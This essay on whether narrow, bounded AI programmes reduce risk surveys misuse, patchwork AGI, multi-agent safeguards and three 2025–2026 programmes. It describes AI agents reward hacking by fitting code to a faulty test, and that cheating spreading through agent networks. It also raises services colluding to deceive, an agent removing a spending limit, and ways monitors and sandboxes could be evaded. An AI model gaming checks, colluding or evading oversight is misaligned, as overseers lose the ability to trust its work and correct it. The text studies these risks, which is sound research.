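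The boat did no harm because it could only act inside the game. Suppose a government wants to halve the recorded minutes of power outages, and trains a narrow controller that can only open and close switches. The controller might learn to cut off districts whose meters are slow to report. A general agent with the same target and access to the company's computers might edit the outage records. Both would lower the recorded minutes without making the power supply more reliable, but an engineer could probably anticipate more of the narrow controller's options and check for them.

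Narrowing limits the ways a system can cheat but doesn't reduce its tendency to do so. It also confines the cheating to one domain, whereas a general model that learns to cheat may start to misbehave in other domains, an effect called emergent misalignment. Combining many narrow systems could create problems that none of them has alone.

A system that can take only a few kinds of action can still do a lot of damage if enough people use it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that recommendation algorithms, which only suggest content, can threaten democracy by amplifying hate speech that people then act on. The service is easy to describe, and the company may be meeting its target for clicks or viewing time while this happens. A bounded programme therefore needs limits on side effects as well as a goal, and someone has to check for harms that the target doesn't measure.

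### Misuse of narrow tools

Unlike the developer of a weather model, the developer of a general model has to guard against misuse in every field, because the model can help the same user with chemistry, hacking and fraud. In September 2026, OpenAI said its general-purpose Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to offer the model's strongest abilities in that field only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

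Some narrow tools are dangerous because they work in a dangerous domain. The best-known example is in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. They worked with a small company that used AI to look for new medicines, and tested whether someone could misuse its software. The software proposed large numbers of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. But they had never thought of their ordinary commercial tool as a security risk.

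Biology now has many more tools of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools. The assessors rated 13 "Red" for high concern and 15 "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case. Eight of the 13 "Red" tools are fully open source, so their makers can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

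A survey of 375 of these tools found safeguards against misuse in only 3%, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rules written for general models may also miss them. Governments often use the computing power behind a model to decide whether its developer must report it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that nobody knows how well this predicts the danger of a biological tool.

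These ratings measure what a tool might help someone do, not actual attacks. NTI, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, says that poor data, the complexity of living things, and an inability to extrapolate beyond training data still limit biological AI.

Biological tools are also hard to use without training. RAND considers this a barrier to misuse by nonexperts, but says agents built on language models may weaken it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, adds that combining an agent with a biological tool may create greater risks than either presents alone. A general agent can explain a specialist's tool to a beginner. It might also help someone restore an ability that the tool's developers had filtered out, or get around the tool's safeguards.

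If developers stopped building general agents, beginners would find dangerous tools harder to use, but experts could still use them much as they do now. If developers build more biological tools and keep improving general agents, the risk of misuse could rise. A government that funds bounded missions in biology needs to control access to the results, whatever it does about general AI.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the AI Act is stricter with some specialised systems than with general ones, and compare this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye surgeon. This is a fair argument against lenient rules for general models, but the biology figures are a good reason to regulate some specialised ones strictly.

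### AI research as a dangerous domain

A narrow system could also be risky if it were used for AI research. Suppose a government funds a three-year programme to halve the computing power needed to train a language model. The goal is specific and easy to measure, and a system that only searched for better training methods would be narrow. But every company racing to build AGI could use the results.

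Narrow AI already contributes to general AI in small ways. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrow Google system that decides where to put the components of a computer chip. Google has used it to help design the processors that train its general models, though other researchers dispute how much better it is than existing methods.

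A tool like this speeds up only one stage of the work. If a stage takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a new model, a tool that makes it twice as fast saves only 5% of the total. A system that could do most of an AI researcher's job would matter far more. Aguirre thinks progress could accelerate out of control once AI is as good as people at AI research. Such a system might not stay narrow, since AI research involves programming, mathematics, planning and judgment. The systems now doing most of this work are general models. The more immediate concern is therefore a bounded programme that makes chips or training cheaper for everyone.

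### Concentration of power

Aguirre fears that a few companies could absorb much of the economy if their AI can do nearly every job. Narrow systems might prevent this by dividing the market. If hospitals, banks and power companies each buy AI from different suppliers, no supplier can dictate terms to all of them.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare general AI to the company towns of the 19th and 20th centuries, where the main employer also owned most of the shops and houses. Workers depended on the employer for nearly everything, and it struggled to provide every service it had promised. As a more recent example, they say the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's cloud services may have endangered all of the company's customers, including those who used only some of its products.

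A specialised system can still make its owner very powerful. The investment firm BlackRock's Aladdin system managed $21.6 trillion of assets in 2020, and Google earned about $238 billion from advertising in 2023. A government could also use facial recognition to track its opponents without general AI.

Specialised products can still depend on the same supplier, because many are adapted from general models. If a hospital's assistant and a bank's fraud detector both run on one company's model, both customers depend on that company. Narrowing would spread power only if the makers of specialised systems could do without the developers of general models, or could easily switch between them. The evidence here is mostly historical analogy, and competition law might do more to spread power than any limit on generality.

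### What general models found in cryptography

Giving up general systems could also mean giving up discoveries that make people safer. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have been there all along.

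The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected. They reported the weaknesses to the government and are withholding their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had helped researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

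Critics of general AI can reasonably treat the December announcement as a warning. A company that builds a general model has to find out whether the model can break codes, design pathogens or hack power stations, and it may not think to test for every dangerous ability. If someone had stolen one of these models, or a less careful developer had built it, attackers might have learned of the weaknesses first.

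The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If careful developers had built only narrow systems, the weaknesses would still exist, and a hostile government might have found them in secret. This argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If they are many years behind, a slower pace would have left more time to replace the old cryptography before anyone could break it.

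A bounded code-breaking programme might have found the same weaknesses, since success is easy to check. If so, it would have produced a narrow tool in a very dangerous domain. Breadth may have helped, as it did when an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to solve a problem about points on a plane. Nobody outside the companies can judge how much breadth mattered here while the methods remain secret.

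The announcement is also relevant to the case for specifications. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, as a specialised component that people can trust because experts have studied it for decades. The companies have not named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses, and SHA-256 may not be among them. But their discovery shows that a component can have a precise specification, survive years of expert attacks, and still contain a serious flaw.

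### How far narrowing reduces each risk

The estimates below assume that narrow systems replace general ones. If developers build both, the general systems remain as dangerous as before.

| Risk | Reduction from narrowing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Moderate, if someone tests the system thoroughly and people use it as intended | Strong that a specialised system can be safe; weak that it is safer than a general one |
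| Loss of control | Large, although reward hacking remains | Moderate: sound reasoning and incidents with general agents, but no measure of the catastrophic risk |
| Misuse by beginners | Large in most fields, smaller where dangerous tools are easy to use | Moderate: biological tools require expertise that general agents can partly replace |
| Misuse by experts in a dangerous field | Little or none | Moderate: assessments of what tools can do, but no record of attacks |
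| A faster race to AGI | None if the narrow system improves AI research, and possibly an increase | Weak: mostly reasoning, with a few small examples |
| Concentration of power | Small and uncertain | Weak: historical analogies, with clear counterexamples |

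## What happens when many bounded systems are combined?

Drexler's AI services would be general only as a collection. A program that can call any of them therefore gives its operator something close to a general-purpose system. If the program also chooses which service to call next without waiting for a person, the combined system is autonomous too. It could then have all three of Aguirre's dangerous properties, even though each part still looks like a tool.

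Most collections of bounded systems are not general. AlphaFold, a weather model and a chess program together do three things well. Each takes a different kind of data, and none can turn a request in English into a job for the others. A general collection needs to cover far more tasks and usually needs a coordinator. Today the coordinator is often a general language model, as in Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator.

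Combining services also weakens the argument that small modules are easy to test. A developer with 100 services can test each one separately, but a program could call them in a million chains of three, and some services would receive inputs that nobody had tested.

### A research pipeline

Suppose a government funds a programme to find a better electrolyte, the substance that carries charge inside a battery. Its contractors build four services. The first reads papers and returns the relevant findings. The second uses those findings and earlier results to plan the next experiments. The third writes code to run the instruments and analyse the measurements. The fourth orders chemicals and books time at an automated laboratory. Each service stops when its task is done, so each is bounded in Drexler's sense. A short script calls them in turn, then starts again with the new results.

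The script could give the pipeline an open-ended, long-term goal that none of its services has. A script written to continue until the electrolyte is as good as possible would never stop, because a better one might always exist. A shared file of notes would let the pipeline follow a strategy for months, even if each service keeps no record of a job after it ends.

The planner can also introduce risk. If developers train it on how much the final results improve, it will learn to favour plans that first secure more money, computing power or laboratory time. The ordering service would carry out those plans even if it had no goal of acquiring resources itself. If the coding service can edit the script, it could also remove a spending limit that was slowing the work down.

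The contractors can guard against all of this by capping the number of rounds, fixing the budget, restricting orders to a list of chemicals and keeping the script where the coding service can't change it. They can also have a person approve every order, but 200 orders a day at ten minutes each would take 33 hours of staff time. A team in a hurry would be tempted to approve orders automatically, which would be enough to turn the set of tools into an agent.

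### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they think AGI could first appear in a network of this kind. They call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Agents that each fall short of AGI would reach it together by passing each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool.

Their example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A fourth assigns these jobs and combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

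They expect companies to build such networks because the strongest models cost too much for most tasks. Businesses will often prefer cheaper specialised agents and software that routes work between them. Standard communication protocols make these agents easier to connect. General ability might then build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. It might not require a central coordinator if agents can find and buy each other's skills. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for a system that sets its own objectives.

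People might not notice at first if a group of bounded systems gained general capabilities, since most safety tests examine one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusual amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which builds on their hypothesis, describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

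When Tomašev and colleagues first published the hypothesis, most models had time horizons of less than three hours on software tasks. Single agents have improved so much since then that one may well reach AGI before any patchwork does. But the hypothesis would matter more if developers adopted bounded missions, because combining specialised systems would be the main remaining route to general AI, and a rule that limited only individual models would not block it.

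Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade services. Agents would work in a sandbox, with monitored connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each would have a verified legal owner and a registered role that determines which data and tools it can use. Before taking on a risky task, an agent might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt activity that grew suspiciously fast.

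The second layer is a minimum standard for every agent, including a reliable way to stop it and any work it has delegated. The third is monitoring by software and independent human overseers. Some thresholds for intervention would be secret, because agents might learn to stay just below known ones. The last layer is external regulation, such as liability, compulsory insurance and limits on how much computing power one group of agents can accumulate.

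They suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can inspect the messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. Every connection that makes the sandbox useful is a possible way out of it. A capable network could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Someone could also take over the central monitoring system and turn it off. Many of the safeguards still need to be developed, so the proposal is mostly a research agenda for now.

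### Cheating among AI agents

Experiments on groups of agents support the worry that testing each agent alone is not enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

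When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labeled with whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated even without an example to copy. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. This is a problem for bounded missions, which work by stating how success will be measured.

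Catching the cheats did not prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. Warnings from honest agents kept the final rate to 12%. In teams, warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

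The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent therefore seems an easy and useful precaution.

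About four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This difference isn't a safe basis for ranking companies, though, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

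The experiments are strong evidence that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. They are much weaker evidence about teams of narrow systems, because these agents were general models doing a bounded job. They could read a teammate's program, interpret the label and write their own version of the trick. A protein model can do none of this, though it can still pass on a wrong answer. The results apply best to pipelines in which one general model fills every role, a common arrangement today. They are not evidence that the agents conspired, since an agent could copy a teammate without sharing a plan.

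The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes possibly similar cases outside the laboratory, where bad behaviour seems to have spread between agents, though how strongly is unclear.

### Can services check one another?

Drexler replies to fears about combined systems by arguing that a set of services is not a single agent. The services have no shared goal, and a user can choose between competing ones or have one propose a plan and another look for flaws in it. Drexler thinks it would be strange to assume that they would naturally merge into one agent with one purpose.

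Drexler accepts that services might collude to deceive people. He argues that collusion is harder among many different systems that each make a single decision rather than dealing with each other repeatedly, see little of what the others do, and can each stop the collusion by exposing it. He therefore wants the proposers and critics to be numerous and varied, with no memory of earlier cases and only the information that each task requires. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he uses game theory to look for conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence.

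Independence matters even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. If each of k critics independently misses a share m of the bad plans, the share that gets past all of them is

m^k

If their errors were independent, five critics that each miss 10% of bad plans would together miss only one in 100,000. But if 5% of bad plans exploit a blind spot that all the critics share, at least 5% will get through, however many critics there are. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a shared failure can look exactly like agreement, because every agent confidently gives the same answer.

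Many teams of agents today don't meet Drexler's conditions. The agents are often copies of one model, share a memory, and work together for many rounds. Tomašev and colleagues consider copies an advantage because they reduce conflict within the group. The teams that are easiest to coordinate may therefore be the worst at checking their own work. Using models from different companies should help, but those models have probably learned from much of the same text.

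Narrow systems could be very useful as critics. A physics simulator or a proof checker is unlikely to have the same blind spots as a language model, and it can't be swayed by persuasive arguments. In the battery pipeline, a simulator could test the planner's proposals without reading its arguments for them, but no simulator can test whether a plan to reorganise a company is wise. Restricting communication between systems also makes long projects harder, because they often depend on context that is hard to pass on in pieces, as Ngo argued about his essay.

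Drexler thinks harmful interactions that nobody intended will probably be routine even when systems are kept separate. He also expects a system of services to show what he calls tropisms, after the way a plant grows toward light without wanting to. Users keep useful services and pay for more of them, so the system as a whole tends to preserve itself and gather resources. He compares it to the global economy, which does the same without having a will.

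### Drift with no system at fault

An economy can reach an outcome that nobody chose, even though it has no goals of its own. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that begins with software for advising managers. The advice is good, so companies let the software direct their staff, and companies that don't fall behind. The automated companies start trading mostly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. This "production web" sells people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that it has harmed them. By the time people realise that the companies are not pursuing human interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

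Critch then varies the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do in one version and the banks automate and keep up in another. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little, so he also wants people to work on reducing the competitive pressure. Drexler's safeguards against collusion don't help here, because the companies never need to collude. According to Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Drexler himself now stresses the institutions that people need to direct AI.

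*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the economy might stop serving people. People influence the economy through deliberate choices, such as what they buy, and because it depends on them. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, they lose their wages and their power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. The paper concludes that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

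Bounded missions could add to the problem because they need measurable targets. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Drexler's report, relays a worry that AI services will be better at raising profits or clicks than at vaguer aims, such as giving users something of real value.

These are scenarios rather than forecasts based on data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and notes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. An automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would presumably warn them that the company was heading for an outcome they would hate. But a board that is losing to faster rivals may already have told it to stop asking for approval. In that case the companies need an agreement to slow down together, which a more obedient AI could not provide on its own.

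Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left other work for people to move into. A few bounded AI programmes would probably do the same, but a set of services that covered nearly every job would leave people as little to do as an AGI would. People are protected by the jobs that no service can do, and each successful new programme could leave fewer such jobs.

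## Have recent bounded AI programmes stayed bounded?

Decisions by three organisations in November 2025 offer a rough test of whether bounded AI programmes keep their limits. A British research agency cancelled the specialised machine learning in one of its safety programmes, the US government launched a programme to apply AI to a list of scientific problems, and Microsoft promised superintelligence for particular domains. A year later, all three were using or building general-purpose models, though the American programme had never promised otherwise.

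### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of ARPA, has a £59 million Safeguarded AI programme that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in dangerous settings under mathematical guarantees of safety.

The plan relied on a "gatekeeper", which works roughly as follows. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to run a power grid. Engineers have already written a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour. The AI has to supply a certificate, meaning evidence that its proposal meets the specification, and a small program checks the certificate before anything happens to the grid. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the current statement of the programme's aims, mentions specifications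 that compare the risk of harm with the risk of doing nothing. For a blackout, one could be written as

P(blackout | AI's plan) − P(blackout | no action) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number that people choose.

A good certificate is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, V, which gives every state of the grid a number that is lowest in normal operation. If

V(next state) < V(current state)

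whenever the grid is away from normal, then the grid always moves back toward normal. The AI can search for V by any method, because the checker tests only the result. People therefore don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the grid. If the model leaves out ice on the power lines, the proof can be correct and the lights can still go out.

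Under the original terms on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, one nonprofit would get £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to develop the machine learning, and it would need strong governance and security. Other teams would use the gatekeeper to build products for single domains, such as energy networks or clinical trials. ARIA called the workflow "general-purpose" because the same method would apply in every domain, but each product would have a limited job and a proof that it stayed within its limits.

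ARIA cancelled the £18 million award after funding a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon "by default", so he saw much less value in the programme having its own team and thought he would probably reject all the applicants.

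The programme director hadn't considered stopping the competition so close to its deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The director quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARPA-style directors are free to change course, which can help keep a programme within its bounds, but here that freedom let the director drop a bound almost overnight.

Dalrymple's forecast looks sound. General models have since become very good at formal proof. Williams reported that a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the award would also have paid for a well-governed nonprofit that could build such systems itself, which progress at AI companies doesn't provide. The programme now depends on models whose training it doesn't control.

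ARIA later dropped the next round of applications too. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. That would help most if developers kept the most dangerous models behind controlled services, because a safe service does little to stop someone who can download a dangerous model. ARIA concluded that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The existing application projects could still finish, including one in which a start-up interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

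Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. She expects "fleets of AI agents" to write software along with proofs that it is correct. As evidence of what agents can already do, she cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

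Cybersecurity comes first, with eight projects sharing £22 million. Teams work in eight-week sprints to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks what they build. This follows the model of an earlier DARPA programme, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. People wrote those proofs at great expense, and Ammann is betting that AI will make proofs cheap enough for much larger systems.

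The programme has kept its end date and still requires proof, and the proof checkers are narrow. But it no longer plans to build specialised AI, and its scope has widened from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and scientific modelling.

The programme may also help general models improve. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train on, and that the programme's open-source tools could be invaluable to them. He pointed out that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Training on proofs could therefore reduce reward hacking, but it would also make general models more capable. One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

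ARIA's change of course is the most informative of the three cases because profit doesn't explain it. ARIA is a public agency, and the director of its programme for safer AI had spent years developing the idea behind it. He gave up specialised machine learning because he thought general models would make it redundant.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The order opens by describing a race for global technology dominance in AI, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, so the programme was never an alternative to that race.

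The Genesis Mission is bounded by a list of national challenges, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) groups under energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026. The first call for proposals offered $293 million, and the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

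In October the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, an average of about $13 million each. These and six smaller awards brought the first-year total to 297 awards. Many of the 12 projects have clearly bounded goals. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists one team that will build a simulation of a fusion device, another that will design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and a third that will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size so that AI models can learn from it.

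It's hard to tell from these projects' goals which AI systems the researchers will use. The Department of Energy doesn't name a model for each project, but it gives the teams access to a shared platform with frameworks for AI agents and advanced models from industry partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the partners. Some projects will produce specialised systems, such as tools that predict how enzymes work. Others seem more like teams of general agents. One will use several agents to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and another will design and run particle accelerators autonomously.

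Private companies have a large role in the Genesis Mission. Eleven partners have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, about eight times what the first call for proposals offered (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Large teams could apply only with an industry partner. A laboratory with free credits for a general model has a reason to try that model before it trains a specialised one.

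In August 2026 the US Department of Energy also started an initiative with companies, laboratories and universities to develop open-weight foundation models for scientific research, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. A model for all of science would be narrower than a general assistant but far broader than AlphaFold.

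The main goal is much vaguer than those of the projects. Doubling in ten years requires growth of g a year, where

(1 + g)^10 = 2

so g is about 7.2%. But 7.2% of what? Counting papers would reward laboratories for letting AI write more of them. Counting solved problems would run into the Fields medallists' complaint that a solution no longer guarantees understanding. In October 2026, nearly a year after the launch, the department announced a "metascience" initiative, meaning research on how science itself works, to advance the doubling goal. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) gives no measure or starting value. Azoulay and colleagues thought the ARPA model suited only missions with measurable goals. By that standard, the RNA database qualifies and the mission as a whole does not yet.

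The department promised "AI-driven" discovery in the July round of awards and promised to advance "Super Intelligence" in the October round. The wording changed because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents, although it looks like a move from solving listed problems to building a superhuman general system. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and existing grants and contracts are exempt. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

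Agencies haven't applied the "superintelligence" rebrand consistently. Half of the 12 projects in the October announcement still have "AI" in their descriptions, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The renaming is therefore no evidence that the projects have changed. It does show some enthusiasm for generality, since the White House justified it by arguing that today's systems do much more than automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence". It also makes official documents harder to interpret, because the same term now covers both a tool that predicts enzymes and a machine more intelligent than any human.

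The source of the mission's money is also disputed. Reports have accused Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, of diverting other research funds to it, which he disputed in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A letter to the government from the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists in universities, industry and national laboratories, doesn't allege any diversion, but it does show that researchers are worried about funding. Its top request is more money for the physical sciences and other core subjects. It asks for an extra $400 million for foundational research, and $600 million for a group of national missions that includes Genesis, quantum technology and fusion.

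If the reports are right, the mission has taken funding from physicists and chemists, while the companies that build general models have gained a large new group of users. The displaced research would not be the kind that worries critics of the race to AGI. Even if Gil is right, nothing in the programme reduces work on general-purpose AI.

Genesis has not drifted in the way ARIA's programme did, because it limited the problems teams work on but placed no limits on the AI systems they use. A team that uses a general agent to find a better rare-earth process is doing what the government asked.

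### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made the company's promise in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). Days earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. Suleyman rejected a race to AGI and proposed superhuman systems that would be "problem-oriented", tend to be domain-specific, and have limited autonomy. His main example was medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator had already done well on difficult published cases. He also hoped AI would help produce cheap, clean energy.

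The company has since worked on both medicine and general models. In June 2026 it introduced a general reasoning model and announced a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. More medical work followed in October. In November it introduced MAI-2, a base model, which has completed its broad initial training and is ready for developers to adapt.

Microsoft could argue that this is consistent with the essay. Its diagnostic orchestrator works by directing a general model. Building medical products this way requires a general model, and until recently Microsoft got its strongest ones from OpenAI. A base model of its own would let it build specialised products without depending on another developer. If Microsoft then restricted each product to one domain, its deployments would be bounded.

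But Suleyman's case for domain-specific systems was about safety, and a general base model keeps its other abilities regardless of what the medical product lets users do. His promise was also too vague to break, because a system that "tends toward" one domain can still have abilities in many others, and he set no measure or deadline. His third example was an AI companion for everyone, which would need to talk about almost anything. Microsoft also sells general assistants to offices and programmers, so it had strong commercial reasons to train general models regardless of Suleyman's plans for medicine.

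Microsoft's case is therefore weaker evidence of drift than ARIA's. It better supports the view that a company can sincerely pursue a bounded mission in one part of its business while still pursuing generality elsewhere.

### Programmes that kept their bound

All three of these programmes turned to general models, but others have not. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund, began running its own AI forecasting system in February 2025, alongside its older physics-based model. The system learned from decades of weather records. It takes recent measurements from across the globe, such as temperature, wind and pressure, predicts their values six hours later, and repeats the process from each prediction to forecast further ahead. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces many forecasts at once to show how uncertain the weather is.

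Both versions only forecast weather. The centre had a fixed job long before it used AI. As with GraphCast, broad training on text would help the system little, and no general model could take over its job. So Dalrymple's reason for cancelling his award didn't apply here.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Google's parent Alphabet founded in 2021, is a similar case. In 2024 it and DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. This task is broader than the original AlphaFold's but still within molecular biology. AlphaFold 3's new abilities came from new molecular data and a new design, and they didn't require a system that could hold a conversation.

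These programmes have stayed bounded for years without anyone enforcing it, but they don't show that bounded programmes replace general AI. Alphabet owns both Isomorphic and DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, so its investors don't have to choose between the two approaches. Even if Isomorphic succeeded completely, Alphabet would still be one of the leading developers of general systems.

### Why general models came in

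ARIA needed software and proofs, Microsoft needed medical reasoning, and many of the Genesis teams need to plan experiments and write code. General models are strong at all of these, but not at forecasting the weather or predicting molecular structures. So the kind of task seems to predict better than the kind of organisation whether a programme turns to general models. A public agency, a government department and a company all turned to them, while another public body and another company did not. This agrees with the results of competitions and benchmarks, where specialised systems held their lead mostly in the natural sciences.

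None of the three programmes limited what its AI systems could do outside their task. ARIA came closest by planning to prove that each product behaved safely, but a proof about a grid controller's output can hold even if the AI that designed the controller is general.

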